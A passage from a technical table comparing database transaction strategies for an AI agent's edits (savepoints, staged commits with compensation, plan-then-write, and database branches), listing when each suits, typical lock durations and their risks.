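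|---|---|---|---|
| Savepoints in one transaction | The next step depends on uncommitted changes, and the task is short | Locks for up to 690 seconds, overflow from update 65 | Other people wait, or a timeout discards everything |
| Short committed stages with compensation | The task is long or includes outside effects, and each stage is valid by itself | Seven commits, locks for up to 90 seconds | Others act on a stage that the agent later has to reverse |
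| Planning first, then one short transaction | The model can work out the changes from reading alone | Locks for about 0.35 seconds | The data changes before the write, so the harness must check it |
| A database branch | The agent has to keep and compare several alternatives, or test large schema changes | 700 seconds on the branch, then one short transaction in production | The branch goes out of date, and merging may be impossible |
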